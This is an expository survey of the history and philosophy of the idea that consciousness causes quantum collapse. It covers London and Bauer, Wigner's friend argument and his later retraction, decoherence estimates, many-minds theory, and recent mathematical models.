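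The philosopher Steven French has argued since 2002 that this misses London's training in phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded as the study of how things present themselves in experience. *From a Lost History to a New Future* (French 2020) recounts that London met the phenomenologist Alexander Pfänder while studying in Munich, and that Pfänder urged him to turn an essay into a dissertation. The dissertation appeared in 1923 in a yearbook that Husserl edited. "Immanent knowledge" is a phenomenological term for knowledge of one's own experience that one can't doubt.

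On French's reading, introspection is an act of reflection. While having an experience, a person does not separate herself from what she observes. When she reflects on it, she can describe the experience as that of an "I" who observes an object, and so distinguish herself from the object as the two ends of one relation. The object then has a definite state for her, although her consciousness has not acted on anything. *Consciência e mecânica quântica* (2022), which follows French here, describes the observer as recognising the collapse rather than causing it.

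In *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature*, Wiltsche and Berghofer (2026) compare this with driving. An experienced driver pays attention to the road as a whole and gives no thought to the gear stick until a strange noise makes her notice what she is doing. Reflection makes her situation explicit but doesn't let her choose it; she can't turn a green light red. Wiltsche and Berghofer also point out that London and Bauer add nothing to the Schrödinger equation, though one would expect an addition if they were proposing a new physical effect of the mind.

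The pamphlet's wording supports French, though less decisively than he suggests. He calls the passage about a "mysterious interaction" explicit on the point, but London and Bauer deny there only that an interaction between *apparatus and object* produces the new state. Someone who thought that consciousness produces it could have written the same sentence. Their wording about the observer is better evidence, because she "attributes" a state to the object and gives herself the "right" to do so, which are things one does with a description.

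Other scholars are divided. Abner Shimony criticised the pamphlet in 1963 on the causal reading, but wrote in 1977 that he now thought a phenomenological reading was correct. The philosopher Otávio Bueno denies that the text has any phenomenological basis and prefers a minimal interpretation. Pienaar (2025), in *French on London and Bauer, and QBism*, finds French convincing about what London and Bauer meant, but thinks the resulting position faces difficulties.

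Pienaar objects that this account gives one observer two quantum states. Described from outside, she is entangled with the molecule and pointer, and French treats this description as correct. Yet she herself assigns the molecule and pointer a definite state. The two states can lead to conflicting predictions. For a joint test of all three, like the one above for molecule and pointer, the entangled state again predicts 98 per cent and the definite state 50 per cent.

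Somebody outside would have to test for the conflict, but she could still find out about it. Pienaar points to a thought experiment by Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner in which the outsider tells her the results without destroying the superposition. If the entangled state is the correct one, she will then have to give up the state that introspection entitled her to. Pienaar concludes that French's version is really a many-worlds theory with phenomenology added. That is a serious objection to the position, though it has little bearing on whether London and Bauer held it.

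### What each of them can be said to have claimed

If a counter in a locked room registers a molecule at noon, an hour before a physicist reads it, von Neumann's proof allows us to apply process 1, the collapse, at either time. He doesn't claim in his book that either is when the collapse really happens. London and Bauer, by contrast, held that the molecule and counter only become coupled at noon, and that there is no measurement until the physicist becomes aware of the reading.

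We can therefore attribute to London and Bauer the claim that a measurement is incomplete without a conscious observer, a claim Bohr would have rejected. The consciousness-collapse thesis adds that the physicist's awareness physically changes the counter, so that an interference test on the room would come out differently afterwards. London and Bauer didn't write that, and their remark that little has changed from outside counts against reading them that way. Wigner, who in 1963 recommended their "very nice little book" as a summary of what he called the orthodox view, did make this further claim.

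## Wigner's friend: the argument that minds end superpositions

Wigner argued for the consciousness-collapse thesis in "Remarks on the Mind-Body Question", an essay that physicists usually date to 1961. It first appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology whose editor, the statistician I. J. Good, had asked scientists for "partly-baked ideas". Mackintosh (2019), in *Wigner's friend in context*, complains that most reprints of the essay leave out Good's request. The book also included an article about life on the surfaces of stars. Wigner wrote that earlier guesses on the subject had turned out wrong or unprovable, and that he would not be greatly surprised if his did too.

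### The friend's answer

Wigner imagined an object with two states. It gives off a flash of light in the state |flash⟩ but not in the state |dark⟩. A friend watches for the flash. If the object is in |flash⟩, the friend ends up in the state |saw it⟩ and answers "yes" when asked whether he saw a flash. If the object is in |dark⟩, he ends up in |saw nothing⟩ and answers "no".

Now suppose the object starts in a superposition, α|flash⟩ + β|dark⟩. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the joint state after the friend has looked is

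α|flash⟩|saw it⟩ + β|dark⟩|saw nothing⟩

This is London and Bauer's state without the pointer. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the friend says "yes" 36 per cent of the time, and the object then behaves in later tests as if it had been in the state |flash⟩. He never says "yes" about an object that later behaves as |dark⟩, because the joint state has no term that combines the two. Wigner had no objection to this "so long as I maintain my privileged position as ultimate observer". On this account, the state collapses when the friend's answer reaches Wigner.

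Wigner then asks his friend, "What did you feel about the flash before I asked you?" The friend replies that he has already told Wigner whether he saw a flash. The matter was settled in the friend's mind before Wigner asked anything.

In a note, Wigner cited London and Bauer's description of how an observer knows her own state by introspection. Wigner, however, learns his friend's state only from her report, and has to decide whether to believe it.

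### Three premises

If Wigner believes his friend, the joint state was already either |flash⟩|saw it⟩ or |dark⟩|saw nothing⟩ before the question. This contradicts describing it as a superposition. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a joint "+" test like the one for the molecule and pointer would succeed 98 per cent of the time for the superposition, but 50 per cent for either of these states.

To get this contradiction, Wigner needed three premises:

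1. The friend has a quantum state like anything else, and his looking at the object obeys the linear Schrödinger equation.
2. The quantum state leaves nothing out. Wigner wrote that it can give "all the possible knowledge concerning that object".
3. The friend is conscious in the same way as Wigner, so once he has looked he has one definite impression and not the other.

More than thirty years later, Maudlin showed that nearly the same three statements are incompatible, with a pointer's reading in place of the friend's impression.

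The premise that the quantum state leaves nothing out is easy to overlook. Suppose the friend tosses a coin and sees heads. He gives heads a probability of 1, while Wigner, who hasn't looked, still gives it ½, and there is no contradiction. Cavalcanti (2020), in *The view from a Wigner bubble*, points out that Wigner could likewise have treated the two quantum states as two people's partial information about some underlying fact, but he would then have had to admit that the quantum state is incomplete. Cavalcanti adds that later theorems and experiments put strong limits on theories of this kind. QBists, who take a quantum state to express one person's own expectations, also escape the contradiction. *Respecting One's Fellow*, a 2020 QBist analysis of the thought experiment, holds that the state Wigner assigns has no bearing on what the friend experiences.

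Wigner's view of the quantum state shifted during the essay. At the start he called it "only a suitable language for describing the body of knowledge" that we gain by observing. Zwirn (2026), in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, observes that if the state is only communicable knowledge, the friend has simply learned something that Wigner hasn't, and there is no puzzle. By the end of the essay, however, the state that Wigner ought to assign changes as soon as the friend looks, before Wigner has learned anything. Cavalcanti says that the state is then much more objective than a record of Wigner's knowledge.

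### Why not a friend in "suspended animation"?

If the superposition is a complete description, there is no fact yet about what the friend saw, so Wigner is not merely ignorant of it. Wigner said this would put the friend in "a state of suspended animation" until the friend answered him, and he found the idea absurd.

Wigner did not claim that quantum mechanics rules it out. He conceded that a physicist can avoid the contradiction by declaring it meaningless to ask whether the friend's consciousness contains the impression of a flash. He wrote that denying a friend's consciousness to this extent is "surely an unnatural attitude, approaching solipsism", the view that only one's own mind exists. He thought few people would go along with this denial in their hearts.

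The argument therefore depends on the belief that the friend has a definite experience. Everyone believes this of other people, but quantum theory doesn't supply the belief. This isn't a serious weakness, since a physicist who gave up the belief would also have to stop relying on colleagues' reports. But the belief doesn't explain how the friend came to have a definite experience.

### An atom in place of the friend

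Wigner next replaced the friend with a very simple instrument, an atom that the flash may or may not excite. The mathematics is the same, and the joint state becomes

α|flash⟩|excited⟩ + β|dark⟩|not excited⟩

In this case Wigner had "no doubt" that the superposition is correct and that it is wrong to say the atom was already in one condition or the other. The difference has observable effects, because a joint test like "+" is feasible for two very small systems.

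Linearity applies to both the atom and the friend, and Wigner took the quantum state to be complete in both cases. The cases differ in the premise about a definite impression. We can accept that an atom was neither definitely excited nor definitely unexcited, because we have no independent reason to think it must have been one or the other. We do have a reason to think the friend had a definite impression, because he is conscious and we know from our own case what that is like. Wigner concluded that "the being with a consciousness must have a different role in quantum mechanics" from an inanimate measuring device.

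As an experiment, though, this comparison is badly controlled, because a friend is not only conscious but also far larger and more complicated than an atom. Mackintosh objects that the argument ignores the difference in size and complexity, which isn't quite fair, since Wigner discussed it in a note. The German physicist Günther Ludwig had also concluded that quantum mechanics has limited validity, but he thought it fails for large systems, conscious or not. Wigner replied that there was no clear evidence that the theory becomes less accurate as systems grow. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between small and large. The human eye can detect as few as three quanta of light, and a single flaw in the arrangement of a large crystal's atoms can grossly affect its properties.

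These are reasonable grounds for doubting that size matters, but they don't favour consciousness as the alternative. Wigner wrote that there are "enormous gradations between consciousnesses", down to ants, microscopic animals and plants, so a blurred boundary is as much a problem for his proposal as for Ludwig's. He admitted in the same note that Ludwig might turn out to be right.

### Non-linear equations for conscious beings

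To save the friend's definite impression, Wigner gave up the premise that the friend's observation obeys a linear equation. He proposed that once a conscious being has interacted with the object, the two are in a mixture rather than a superposition: |flash⟩|saw it⟩ with probability |α|², or |dark⟩|saw nothing⟩ with probability |β|². Linear evolution can't turn the original superposition into this mixture, so the equations of quantum mechanics must become "grossly non-linear if conscious beings enter the picture". They must also bring in chance when my friend observes something, whereas in the orthodox theory, Wigner wrote, chance comes in only when *I* do.

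Wigner noticed that the superposition and the mixture are the two ends of a continuous range. He labelled the states in between with an angle δ, which reduces the interference between the two parts but leaves their probabilities alone. For weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the probability that the joint "+" test succeeds works out as

0.5 + 0.48 cos δ

This gives the orthodox 98 per cent at δ = 0, 74 per cent at 60°, and the mixture's 50 per cent at 90°. In all these states the friend says "yes" 36 per cent of the time and his answer always matches the object's state, so asking him can never reveal δ.

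Cavalcanti stresses that this makes Wigner's proposal a different theory with different predictions, not just another interpretation of the old one. It predicts no interference between the two states of a conscious friend, even when nothing else disturbs him. Wigner knew that nobody could test this. He cited David Bohm's remark that for a sufficiently complicated system it may be impossible in practice to tell the mixture from the superposition.

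The proposal was also far from complete. Wigner didn't write down a non-linear equation, or say how fast a mind removes interference or how conscious a creature has to be to do it. He compared his claims to existence theorems in mathematics, which prove that something exists without showing how to construct it.

### Why mind should act on matter

The essay is about the relation of mind and body, and Wigner used the friend as one of two arguments that consciousness affects the physical world. He considered it the weaker one. He found it "entirely cogent" for anyone who accepts orthodox quantum mechanics in all its consequences, but he was reluctant to rest so much on one physical theory because he didn't expect such theories to last.

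A much simpler argument convinced Wigner. The body affects the mind, and we know of no case in which one thing acts on another without being acted on in return, so the mind should affect the body. Wigner used the example of light to explain why nobody had noticed this effect. Bodies affect light, or we couldn't see them. Light also pushes on bodies, but so weakly that physicists would probably never have detected the pressure if theory had not predicted it. The effect of consciousness might be equally small in ordinary experiments. Wigner acknowledged that the few crude attempts to find it had all failed, as far as was known.

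The analogy is less convincing than Wigner thought. Light and mirrors are both physical, and the rule that influence goes both ways is a generalisation about physical things. The rule applies to consciousness only if consciousness is distinct from the brain that produces it. If seeing a flash is a process in the brain, it already acts on the rest of the body through ordinary physics, and no new law is needed.

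Freire notes that Wigner thought conscious beings show the need for "biotonic" laws, which physics does not contain. Wigner also held that the content of consciousness is the primary reality, and that physical objects are concepts we use to connect our impressions. Primas and Esfeld (1997), in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations of Quantum Theory*, trace this view partly to the logical positivists of the 1920s, who wanted to build science on statements about sense experience. They argue that this view explains where Wigner placed the collapse. If only impressions are real beyond doubt, there is little reason to look for a definite result earlier in the measurement chain.

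### When does the collapse happen?

Even if we grant all of Wigner's assumptions about the friend, his argument shows only that the collapse has happened by the time the friend is aware of the result. Before the friend sees anything, light has to enter his eye and set off a signal in the retina, which then travels along the optic nerve. A collapse at any of those stages would leave him with a definite impression, and he would give Wigner the same answers. To show that awareness causes the collapse, Wigner would have to rule out the earlier stages, and his only grounds for doing so are his doubts about a limit based on size. Zwirn makes the same criticism, arguing that linear evolution could break down at the instrument or at the conscious observer, and that Wigner chose the observer because he preferred to keep quantum mechanics valid for everything inanimate.

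Good raised the difficulty in an editorial comment after the essay. He replaced the friend with a semi-transparent photographic plate, with a photoelectric cell behind it that triggers a camera to photograph a clock. Anyone who looks at the photograph later can read off when the flash arrived. If the friend's answer is evidence that the result was settled before Wigner asked, the photograph seems to be equally good evidence that it was settled before anyone looked. Wigner could reply that we know experiences are definite but don't know this about unseen photographs. That reply is consistent, but Good thought that anyone who applies quantum mechanics to all inanimate matter ends up close to the limited solipsism of the philosopher George Berkeley.

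Reichert and Enz (2026), in *Wigner's Friend Paradox Revisited*, work through the scenario on the opposite assumption, that the state collapses when a large system registers the result, "irrespective of whether a conscious observer reads this result". The friend then reads a definite record, and Wigner, who knows the set-up but not the result, gives each possibility its Born-rule probability until he asks. No contradiction arises, and consciousness plays no part in the collapse. Reichert and Enz acknowledge that they don't explain what makes a large system collapse. But Wigner couldn't explain how a mind causes collapse either, so the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer his version to theirs.

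Lawrence (2025) re-examines the essay in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* and reaches a similar verdict. He argues that Wigner's important insight is that the collapse occurs without any action of his own, and that the mechanism he suggested is irrelevant. Lawrence also notes that Wigner never mentions an apparatus. It is hard to imagine an object with two quantum states producing a visible flash without an amplifier, which would be another place where the collapse could happen.

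Lawrence presents Wigner's story alongside an older one, from a 1956 draft of Hugh Everett's doctoral thesis. An observer makes a measurement in a sealed room and writes the result in a notebook. A second observer, outside, calculates that the room is in a superposition. Much later, the second observer walks in, reads the notebook, and expects gratitude for having made the result definite. The first observer rudely replies that he knew the result all along. He adds that if the outsider were right, a third observer could do the same to both of them, and their present conversation would be an illusion.

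Everett, unlike Wigner, concluded that collapse never happens. In his account, the observer in each part of the superposition is aware of only one result. A friend in the state |saw it⟩ will say that he knew the result before Wigner asked, and so will a friend in the state |saw nothing⟩. By linearity, a friend in the superposition of the two is also certain to say it. His answer is therefore not evidence of collapse unless we assume, as Wigner did, that only one of the two impressions ever existed.

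Wigner's account, Everett's and the one based on decoherence are consistent about what the people in the story would experience. Lawrence thinks the three fit together into a consistent picture, but Wigner's theory and Everett's can't both be right about the friend, because they predict different results for the joint "+" test. Later theorems about Wigner's friend build on this conflict.

### Wigner's claim to orthodoxy

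In January 1963 Wigner published *The Problem of Measurement*, which presents his starting point as the standard view. He concluded that the standard theory of measurement is the only one compatible with quantum mechanics as it stands, and that anyone who wants quantum mechanics to provide more than probability connections between successive observations will have to modify its equations. Mackintosh points out that the paper, unlike the essay, does not use consciousness to solve the problem.

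The history in the paper's opening paragraph would have surprised many physicists in Copenhagen. Wigner traced the standard view to Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relation and credited von Neumann with first appreciating the extent of its implications. He recommended London and Bauer's book as a summary and mentioned Bohr's paper on complementarity only in a footnote.

This changed what "orthodox" meant. For Bohr, a measurement is complete once the instrument has made a permanent record. In Wigner's orthodoxy the instrument is another quantum system, so the measurement isn't complete until the chain reaches an observer. Freire interprets the passage as an attempt to claim the intellectual inheritance of the theory's founders while historians in the United States were collecting the founders' papers. Freire also thinks it was no accident that Wigner wrote it after von Neumann and Bohr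 had died. That is doubtful in Bohr's case, because he died in November 1962, less than two months before the paper came out, and Wigner had almost certainly finished it by then.

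## Objections to Wigner and his change of mind

Philosophers and followers of Bohr objected to Wigner's proposal from the start. By the 1980s Wigner himself had given it up, because he had come to accept that no large body is ever isolated from its surroundings.

### Which creatures count, and what came before them

If consciousness collapses quantum states, we need to know which creatures are conscious enough to cause the collapse. Visser (2017), in *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?*, asks what happens if Wigner's friend is a dog, and we could ask the same about a cat or a newborn baby. The philosopher Barry Loewer, in *Consciousness and Quantum Theory*, also asks which experiences count. If only attention to a measurement result triggers a collapse, the theory needs a definition of attention. If any experience is enough, a waking person collapses states all the time.

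Loewer calls this problem remediable, which seems right. We may not know whether a newborn has experiences, but there can still be a fact about it, and a law of nature can depend on facts we haven't established. The problem is harder if consciousness comes in degrees, as Wigner believed. The theory then needs a formula relating the amount of consciousness to the size of the effect, which Wigner didn't have.

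Loewer thinks a different objection is fatal. Nobody was conscious in the first three minutes of the universe, so on Wigner's view its state evolved linearly into an enormous superposition in which some parts contain living things and others don't. Linear evolution alone never turns this superposition into a state in which conscious beings definitely exist. That would take a collapse, which on Wigner's view requires a conscious being. Penrose made a similar point about biological evolution in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The mutations that led to conscious life were presumably quantum events, so they would have stayed in superposition until they produced a conscious creature, whose existence depended on their having actually happened.

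The best reply is to change the trigger, so that a collapse happens as soon as *any part* of the superposition contains a conscious being. The universe then has some chance of collapsing into that part, and if it doesn't, it will get other chances later. Loewer objected that these collapses would start too early and happen too often. He thinks the state of the early universe very probably had parts with conscious beings in them, though presumably with tiny weights. Collapses tend to confine particles, which speeds them up and heats them, so the early universe would have behaved differently from the one we know about. A rule that ignored very small weights might avoid this problem, but it would need a new and arbitrary threshold. The original objection therefore defeats Wigner's own version of the theory, but perhaps not every later version.

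Roselli and Stella (2020), in *The Dead-Alive Physicist experiment*, describe a small version of the same puzzle, in which a drugged physicist will wake up in only one part of a superposition. They argue that her waking can't cause the collapse that makes her awake. The changed trigger for collapse also answers this objection.

Primas and Esfeld raise more ordinary cases. Scientists date prehistoric events by measuring how much of a radioactive substance has decayed, and they assume the decays happened long ago, when nobody was present. In most modern experiments, a computer stores the data, and often processes them, before anyone looks. Wigner could answer that each part of the superposition contains a consistent history, so whoever looks first will find nothing contradictory in the rock or the data file. This answer preserves the predictions, but it implies that the Earth had no definite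 history for most of its existence.

### Why independent observers agree

Abner Shimony wrote to Wigner in May 1961 that he had found the essay on mind and body "extremely stimulating". He was more critical in 1963, in his first published paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics. There he discussed the interpretation, which he traced to von Neumann, that the observer's consciousness reduces the state. Freire quotes him as saying that it seemed free from inconsistencies but was "not supported by psychological evidence", and that it was hard to reconcile with the agreement of several independent observers.

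Suppose Alice and Bob both read the pointer that measures the ammonia molecule. If each of their minds picks a result at random, it is puzzling that they always report the same one. The best reply starts from the state that linear evolution gives:

0.6|up⟩|"UP"⟩|Alice sees "UP"⟩|Bob sees "UP"⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|"DOWN"⟩|Alice sees "DOWN"⟩|Bob sees "DOWN"⟩

Alice and Bob agree in both parts of the state. If Alice becomes aware of the reading first and her awareness collapses the whole state, only one result is left for Bob to see.

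The reply works only if a collapse in one mind holds for every observer. Loewer describes the collapse as spreading instantly from the observer's mind to everything entangled with it. This is awkward if Alice and Bob look at two entangled particles that are far apart, because under relativity there may be no fact about who looked first, and so no fact about whose mind caused the collapse. But other theories of instantaneous collapse have a similar problem, so this isn't an objection specific to the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

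Wigner sometimes treated the collapse as private. In 1964 he wrote that it happens when a result enters "my consciousness, since I am the only observer". On that view, Shimony's question has no good answer, because Bob is just one of the things that Alice observes, and there are no independent observers to agree.

### A mind with no law of action

Loewer classifies the consciousness-collapse thesis as a kind of interactionist dualism. On this view, a complete description of the world must include which physical states are conscious as well as the quantum state, and consciousness has physical effects. A physicist will want to know the law governing those effects. Wigner had argued that whatever acts on something must be acted on in return. That is at best a reason to expect mind to affect matter, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is or how quickly it works.

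After a conference in 1978, the American physicist Howard Brandt wrote to Wigner to ask which non-linear version of quantum mechanics he proposed, and what the angle δ in the 1961 essay had to do with consciousness. The second question baffled Wigner, who replied "What is δ?" and "Where do I speak about this δ?", as Brandt (2004) recalls in *Deconstructing Wigner's Density Matrix Concerning the Mind-Body Question*. To the first, Wigner answered that he was now inclined to modify his ideas on non-linearity and would propose a linear equation.

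In Wigner's defence, someone else might supply the missing law, and Chalmers and McQueen have since tried to do so with precise models.

### The dispute with Rosenfeld and the Italians

Léon Rosenfeld, Bohr's former assistant, wrote in 1965 that the supposed difficulties with quantum measurement came from deficiencies in von Neumann's treatment, and that three Italian physicists, Daneri, Loinger and Prosperi, had completely removed them.

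Daneri, Loinger and Prosperi had published their theory in 1962. A large instrument has an enormous number of internal states for each position of its pointer. When a particle triggers it, the instrument amplifies the signal and settles down, much as a disturbed gas does. They described the particle and its interaction with the instrument by quantum mechanics. For what happened afterwards, they used classical statistical physics and the ergodic theorem, a result about the long-run averages of complicated systems. Their theory gave mathematical form to an idea close to Bohr's view that a measurement ends in irreversible amplification.

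The argument became personal in 1966, when the Italians wrote that recent papers by Wigner, Shimony and others contained no "new substantial contributions to the subject". Wigner complained to the Swiss physicist Josef Jauch that this was not in good taste and could hurt younger people's careers. Wigner and Jauch wrote a reply with Wigner's former student Michael Yanase. They were odd allies, since Jauch (1964) had already argued in *The Problem of Measurement in Quantum Mechanics* that a measurement requires neither consciousness nor a large instrument.

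Their 1967 reply considered the idea that measurement results seem random because they depend on the instrument's exact internal state, which nobody knows. The three physicists answered that this conflicts with linearity. The argument about the pointer applies to every exact internal state in which the instrument is reliable, so none of these states selects a single reading.

Politics and temperament made the dispute between Rosenfeld and Wigner worse. Rosenfeld was a Marxist who distrusted idealism and axioms, while Wigner was a conservative Republican who admired von Neumann's mathematics. When the French physicist Bernard d'Espagnat took Wigner's side on some points, Rosenfeld advised him to return to the pure air of Copenhagen to cure his "wignérite", which he hoped was mild.

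The quarrel ended in 1970 at a summer school in Varenna, on Lake Como. D'Espagnat, who directed the school, invited Prosperi, not Rosenfeld, to speak for the other side. Wigner argued that he and Prosperi were closer than they seemed. Both thought that results are a matter of chance because quantum mechanics does not describe some part of the measurement, which Prosperi took to be the translation from a quantum description into a classical one and Wigner took to be the mind.

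Wigner also pressed Prosperi to define "macroscopic". Large bodies can show quantum behaviour, as when a current flows permanently in a superconductor, so size alone doesn't make something classical. Freire, who interviewed Prosperi in 2003, reports that Prosperi went home to Milan convinced that the measurement problem was still unsolved.

Wigner had the stronger argument in this exchange. If linear evolution applies to the instrument, amplification produces a larger superposition, and if it doesn't, someone has to explain where linear evolution stops applying. But this argument only weakened the Italians' solution and didn't support his own.

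### A dust grain in sunlight

Wigner opened his Varenna talk with a list of six possible solutions. The last came from H. Dieter Zeh, a German physicist who thought that Wigner and the Italians had both mistakenly treated the instrument as a closed system with its own quantum state, when it constantly interacts with its surroundings. Several journals rejected an early version of Zeh's paper in 1967. Wigner supported it, and it appeared in 1970 in the first volume of *Foundations of Physics*.

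This interaction is what produces decoherence. Take a grain of dust in a superposition of two places:

(|left⟩ + |right⟩)/√2

A quantum of light bounces off it. The light leaves in a slightly different state depending on where the grain was, so the two become entangled:

(|left⟩|light from left⟩ + |right⟩|light from right⟩)/√2

The more similar the two states of the light are, the more interference survives for the grain alone. Physicists measure this similarity by the states' overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement could always tell them apart. One quantum of light usually reduces the interference only slightly, but the overlaps multiply. If the overlap is 0.99 for each quantum that bounces off the grain, a thousand of them reduce the interference to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its original size.

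In 1985 Erich Joos and Zeh estimated how fast this happens. For two places a small distance *d* apart, the interference after a time *t* shrinks by the factor

e^(−Λd²t)

where Λ (lambda) depends on the grain and on what is hitting it. Diósi (2004), in *His Function and Its Environmental Decoherence*, gets the same dependence on distance from an equation that treats the surroundings as a random force. Doubling the distance cuts the time to a quarter.

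Suppose the grain has a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the two places are 10⁻⁵ centimetres apart, a hundredth of that radius. For sunlight, Joos and Zeh put Λ at roughly 10²¹ per square centimetre per second. Multiplying by *d*², which is 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, gives 10¹¹ per second, so the interference disappears in about a hundred-billionth of a second. In deep space, with only the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, Λ is about 10⁶, and the interference lasts 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours.

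In air, Joos and Zeh's figure of 10³⁶ would give 10⁻²⁶ seconds, which is too short to take literally because it is less than the time between collisions. Air molecules hit a grain of this size roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ times a second, and one hit is enough to reveal which of the two places the grain is in. The interference therefore lasts less than a billionth of a billionth of a second.

### What decoherence leaves unexplained

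These numbers explain why nobody sees interference between two positions of a dust grain, let alone of a pointer or a cat, but not why the grain is found in one place. The joint state of the grain and all the light still contains both parts, as the joint state of the molecule and the pointer did.

Maudlin's point about ignorance applies to the grain too. Primas and Esfeld make it using the density matrix, a table of numbers that summarises what a measurement on the grain alone can show. The table is the same for a single entangled grain and for a batch of grains that are each definitely on the left or on the right, but this does not mean that the entangled grain is definitely on one side. They call decoherence a necessary but rather weak condition for explaining measurement, and not a sufficient one. Visser agrees that decoherence alone does not make any one result real.

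Decoherence nevertheless weakens Wigner's case. On his proposal, the joint "+" test on the friend and the object succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.48 cos δ, where consciousness drives cos δ to zero. If the air and light around the friend carry away a record of what he saw, ordinary linear quantum mechanics gives the same formula, with the overlap of the surroundings in place of cos δ. Brandt noticed the connection twenty years after his letter, when he was writing about quantum computers, and identified Wigner's cos δ with an overlap of this kind. He pointed out that the calculation would be the same for any complex automaton, conscious or not. So even if someone could do the test on a friend in an ordinary room and found no interference, it would not be evidence that his mind had done anything. (Physicists have made similar estimates for the inside of the brain, which matter more for Penrose's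 theory.)

### Wigner changes his mind

Wigner changed his mind gradually. In 1971 he remarked in print that it is very hard to keep a large body isolated. In 1973 he still thought it unlikely that the superposition principle "applies in full force to beings with consciousness". Primas and Esfeld date his first doubts about describing instruments as isolated quantum systems to 1978.

Wigner stated his change of mind most clearly in 1983, in a passage that Diósi quotes. He described his "earlier belief" that quantum mechanics can always describe the apparatus, which implied that collapse happens only when a living being makes the observation. He credited Zeh with the arguments that convinced him otherwise. He wrote that the surroundings of a large body change its quantum state in a rather short time, "even if it is in intergalactic space", and concluded that quantum mechanics does not apply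 to the detailed behaviour of large bodies. If it already fails for the measuring instrument, no superposition remains for the observer's mind to collapse.

His other reason for changing his mind was that his theory came close to solipsism, which he had used the friend thought experiment to avoid. His 1964 remark about being the only observer shows how close it came. In 1973 he wrote of his "desire for a less solipsistic theory", and in 1977 he hoped that a deeper physics would "let us admit that the world really exists". By 1983 he wanted physics to describe observations, including those of other people and even animals, instead of taking them as its starting point. Ballentine's *A Meeting with Wigner* (2019) reports that in a public discussion at a 1987 conference, Wigner distanced himself from the idea that consciousness plays a direct role in measurement. Mackintosh takes this as a public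 disavowal.

In place of non-linear equations for conscious beings, Wigner proposed in 1982 to add a term to the equation for the density matrix, ρ. Without its labels, it reads

dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] − Σ ε[L, [L, ρ]]

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. The new term contains quantities L connected with the body's angular momentum, and numbers ε that set the strength of the effect. If L has the value *a* in one part of a superposition and *b* in the other, the new term doesn't change their probabilities but shrinks the interference between them at a rate ε(*a* − *b*)². Interference therefore disappears faster when the values are further apart. Consciousness doesn't appear in the equation. In 1986 Wigner wrote that an equation of this kind could also explain why our minds are not in superpositions of different impressions, so he was now applying the general rule to minds too.

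Diósi thinks this may have been the first equation of its type written specifically to model decoherence. But Primas and Esfeld point out that chemists and physicists had used such equations since the 1940s for systems that interact with their surroundings, and had derived them from standard quantum mechanics. In their view, Wigner had not modified the theory and was wrong to think that it covers only isolated systems. An excited atom, for example, emits light only because it interacts with the electromagnetic field, as Wigner knew from helping to work out the theory in 1930.

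They also object to his claim that, with the new equation, the pointer "will assume a definite value". The equation removes interference, but like decoherence, it doesn't explain why a single result occurs. Wigner could have read it as the average effect of real, random collapses in individual bodies, but infinitely many different laws for individual bodies give the same average, and he never proposed a specific law. He had dropped consciousness as the cause of the single result without finding another cause.

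### Everett and many minds

Zeh gave up the idea that a measurement has a single result. He argues in *Website of Prof. H. Dieter Zeh (1932-2018)* that if the state of the whole universe always evolves unitarily, the randomness we observe can't reflect an objective law about how that state changes. This leads to Everett's theory, in which both of the possible impressions of Wigner's friend are real, each in its own branch.

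Several of the objections to Wigner don't apply to Everett's interpretation. No creature has to cause a collapse, so it doesn't matter whether dogs are conscious. The early universe needs no first observer, because the branches containing living things are part of the quantum state. Alice and Bob agree in every branch, for the reason given above, without anything spreading from one mind to the other. Decoherence also has a clear role, which is to keep the branches from interfering with each other.

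In 1971, *Physics Today* printed six letters responding to Bryce DeWitt's defence of Everett's theory, including Ballentine's *The formalism is not the interpretation*. Some correspondents found the theory as arbitrary as earlier proposals, and others worried about the past of a universe that keeps splitting. Loewer doesn't mind the theory's extravagance but shares Maudlin's worry about probability. He also points out that we can divide a quantum state into parts in infinitely many ways, so something has to determine which parts count as worlds.

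Loewer and the philosopher David Albert suggested in 1988 that consciousness could help with both. In their many-minds theory, the parts that matter are those in which a brain's state supports a definite experience. A physicist who reads the ammonia pointer ends up with some minds that see "UP" and others that see "DOWN". The physical state never collapses, and an unread pointer has no definite reading. Consciousness therefore matters as much as it did for Wigner, but it doesn't act on anything.

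One can get the Born rule by saying that 36 per cent of the physicist's minds see "UP". Critics reply that a proportion of minds is not a chance that something will happen to *me*. Alternatively, one can say that each mind moves at random into one of the parts, with a 36 per cent probability of entering the "UP" part. This provides a real chance, but then no physical fact determines which later mind continues mine. Loewer admits that this kind of dualism is very hard to believe.

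Shimony's worry about agreement also arises here in a strange form. Suppose each person had only one mind, and Alice's went to "UP" while Bob's went to "DOWN". Alice would still hear Bob say "UP", but she would be talking to a body whose mind had gone elsewhere. Albert and Loewer avoided this by giving everyone infinitely many minds, so that some of Bob's minds are present in whichever part Alice finds herself in. Loewer now calls the theory far-fetched and says he and Albert found it intriguing but never quite advocated it.

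## Mathematical models in which consciousness triggers collapse

Wigner never wrote down the non-linear equation that his proposal needed, and Tomaz and colleagues describe the idea as discredited. A few physicists and philosophers have still tried to supply the equation. The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have gone into the most detail, although they say they are exploring the idea rather than endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds theories.

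### A strict ban on superposed experiences

Wigner thought it absurd that his friend could be in a superposition of two impressions. The obvious way to make this precise is a law that conscious states are never in superposition, even for an instant. Suppose that each total state of experience (everything a person sees, hears, feels and thinks at one moment) has a matching brain state. When an observer looks at the ammonia pointer, linear evolution carries the superposition through her eye and optic nerve to the point where these brain states would be superposed too. The law forbids this, so the brain, pointer and molecule collapse together to one outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule.

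Such a law has the same effect as continuously measuring everyone's conscious state. Chalmers and McQueen suggest imagining that God does the measuring. Unfortunately, measuring a quantum system often enough stops it from changing. This is called the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible.

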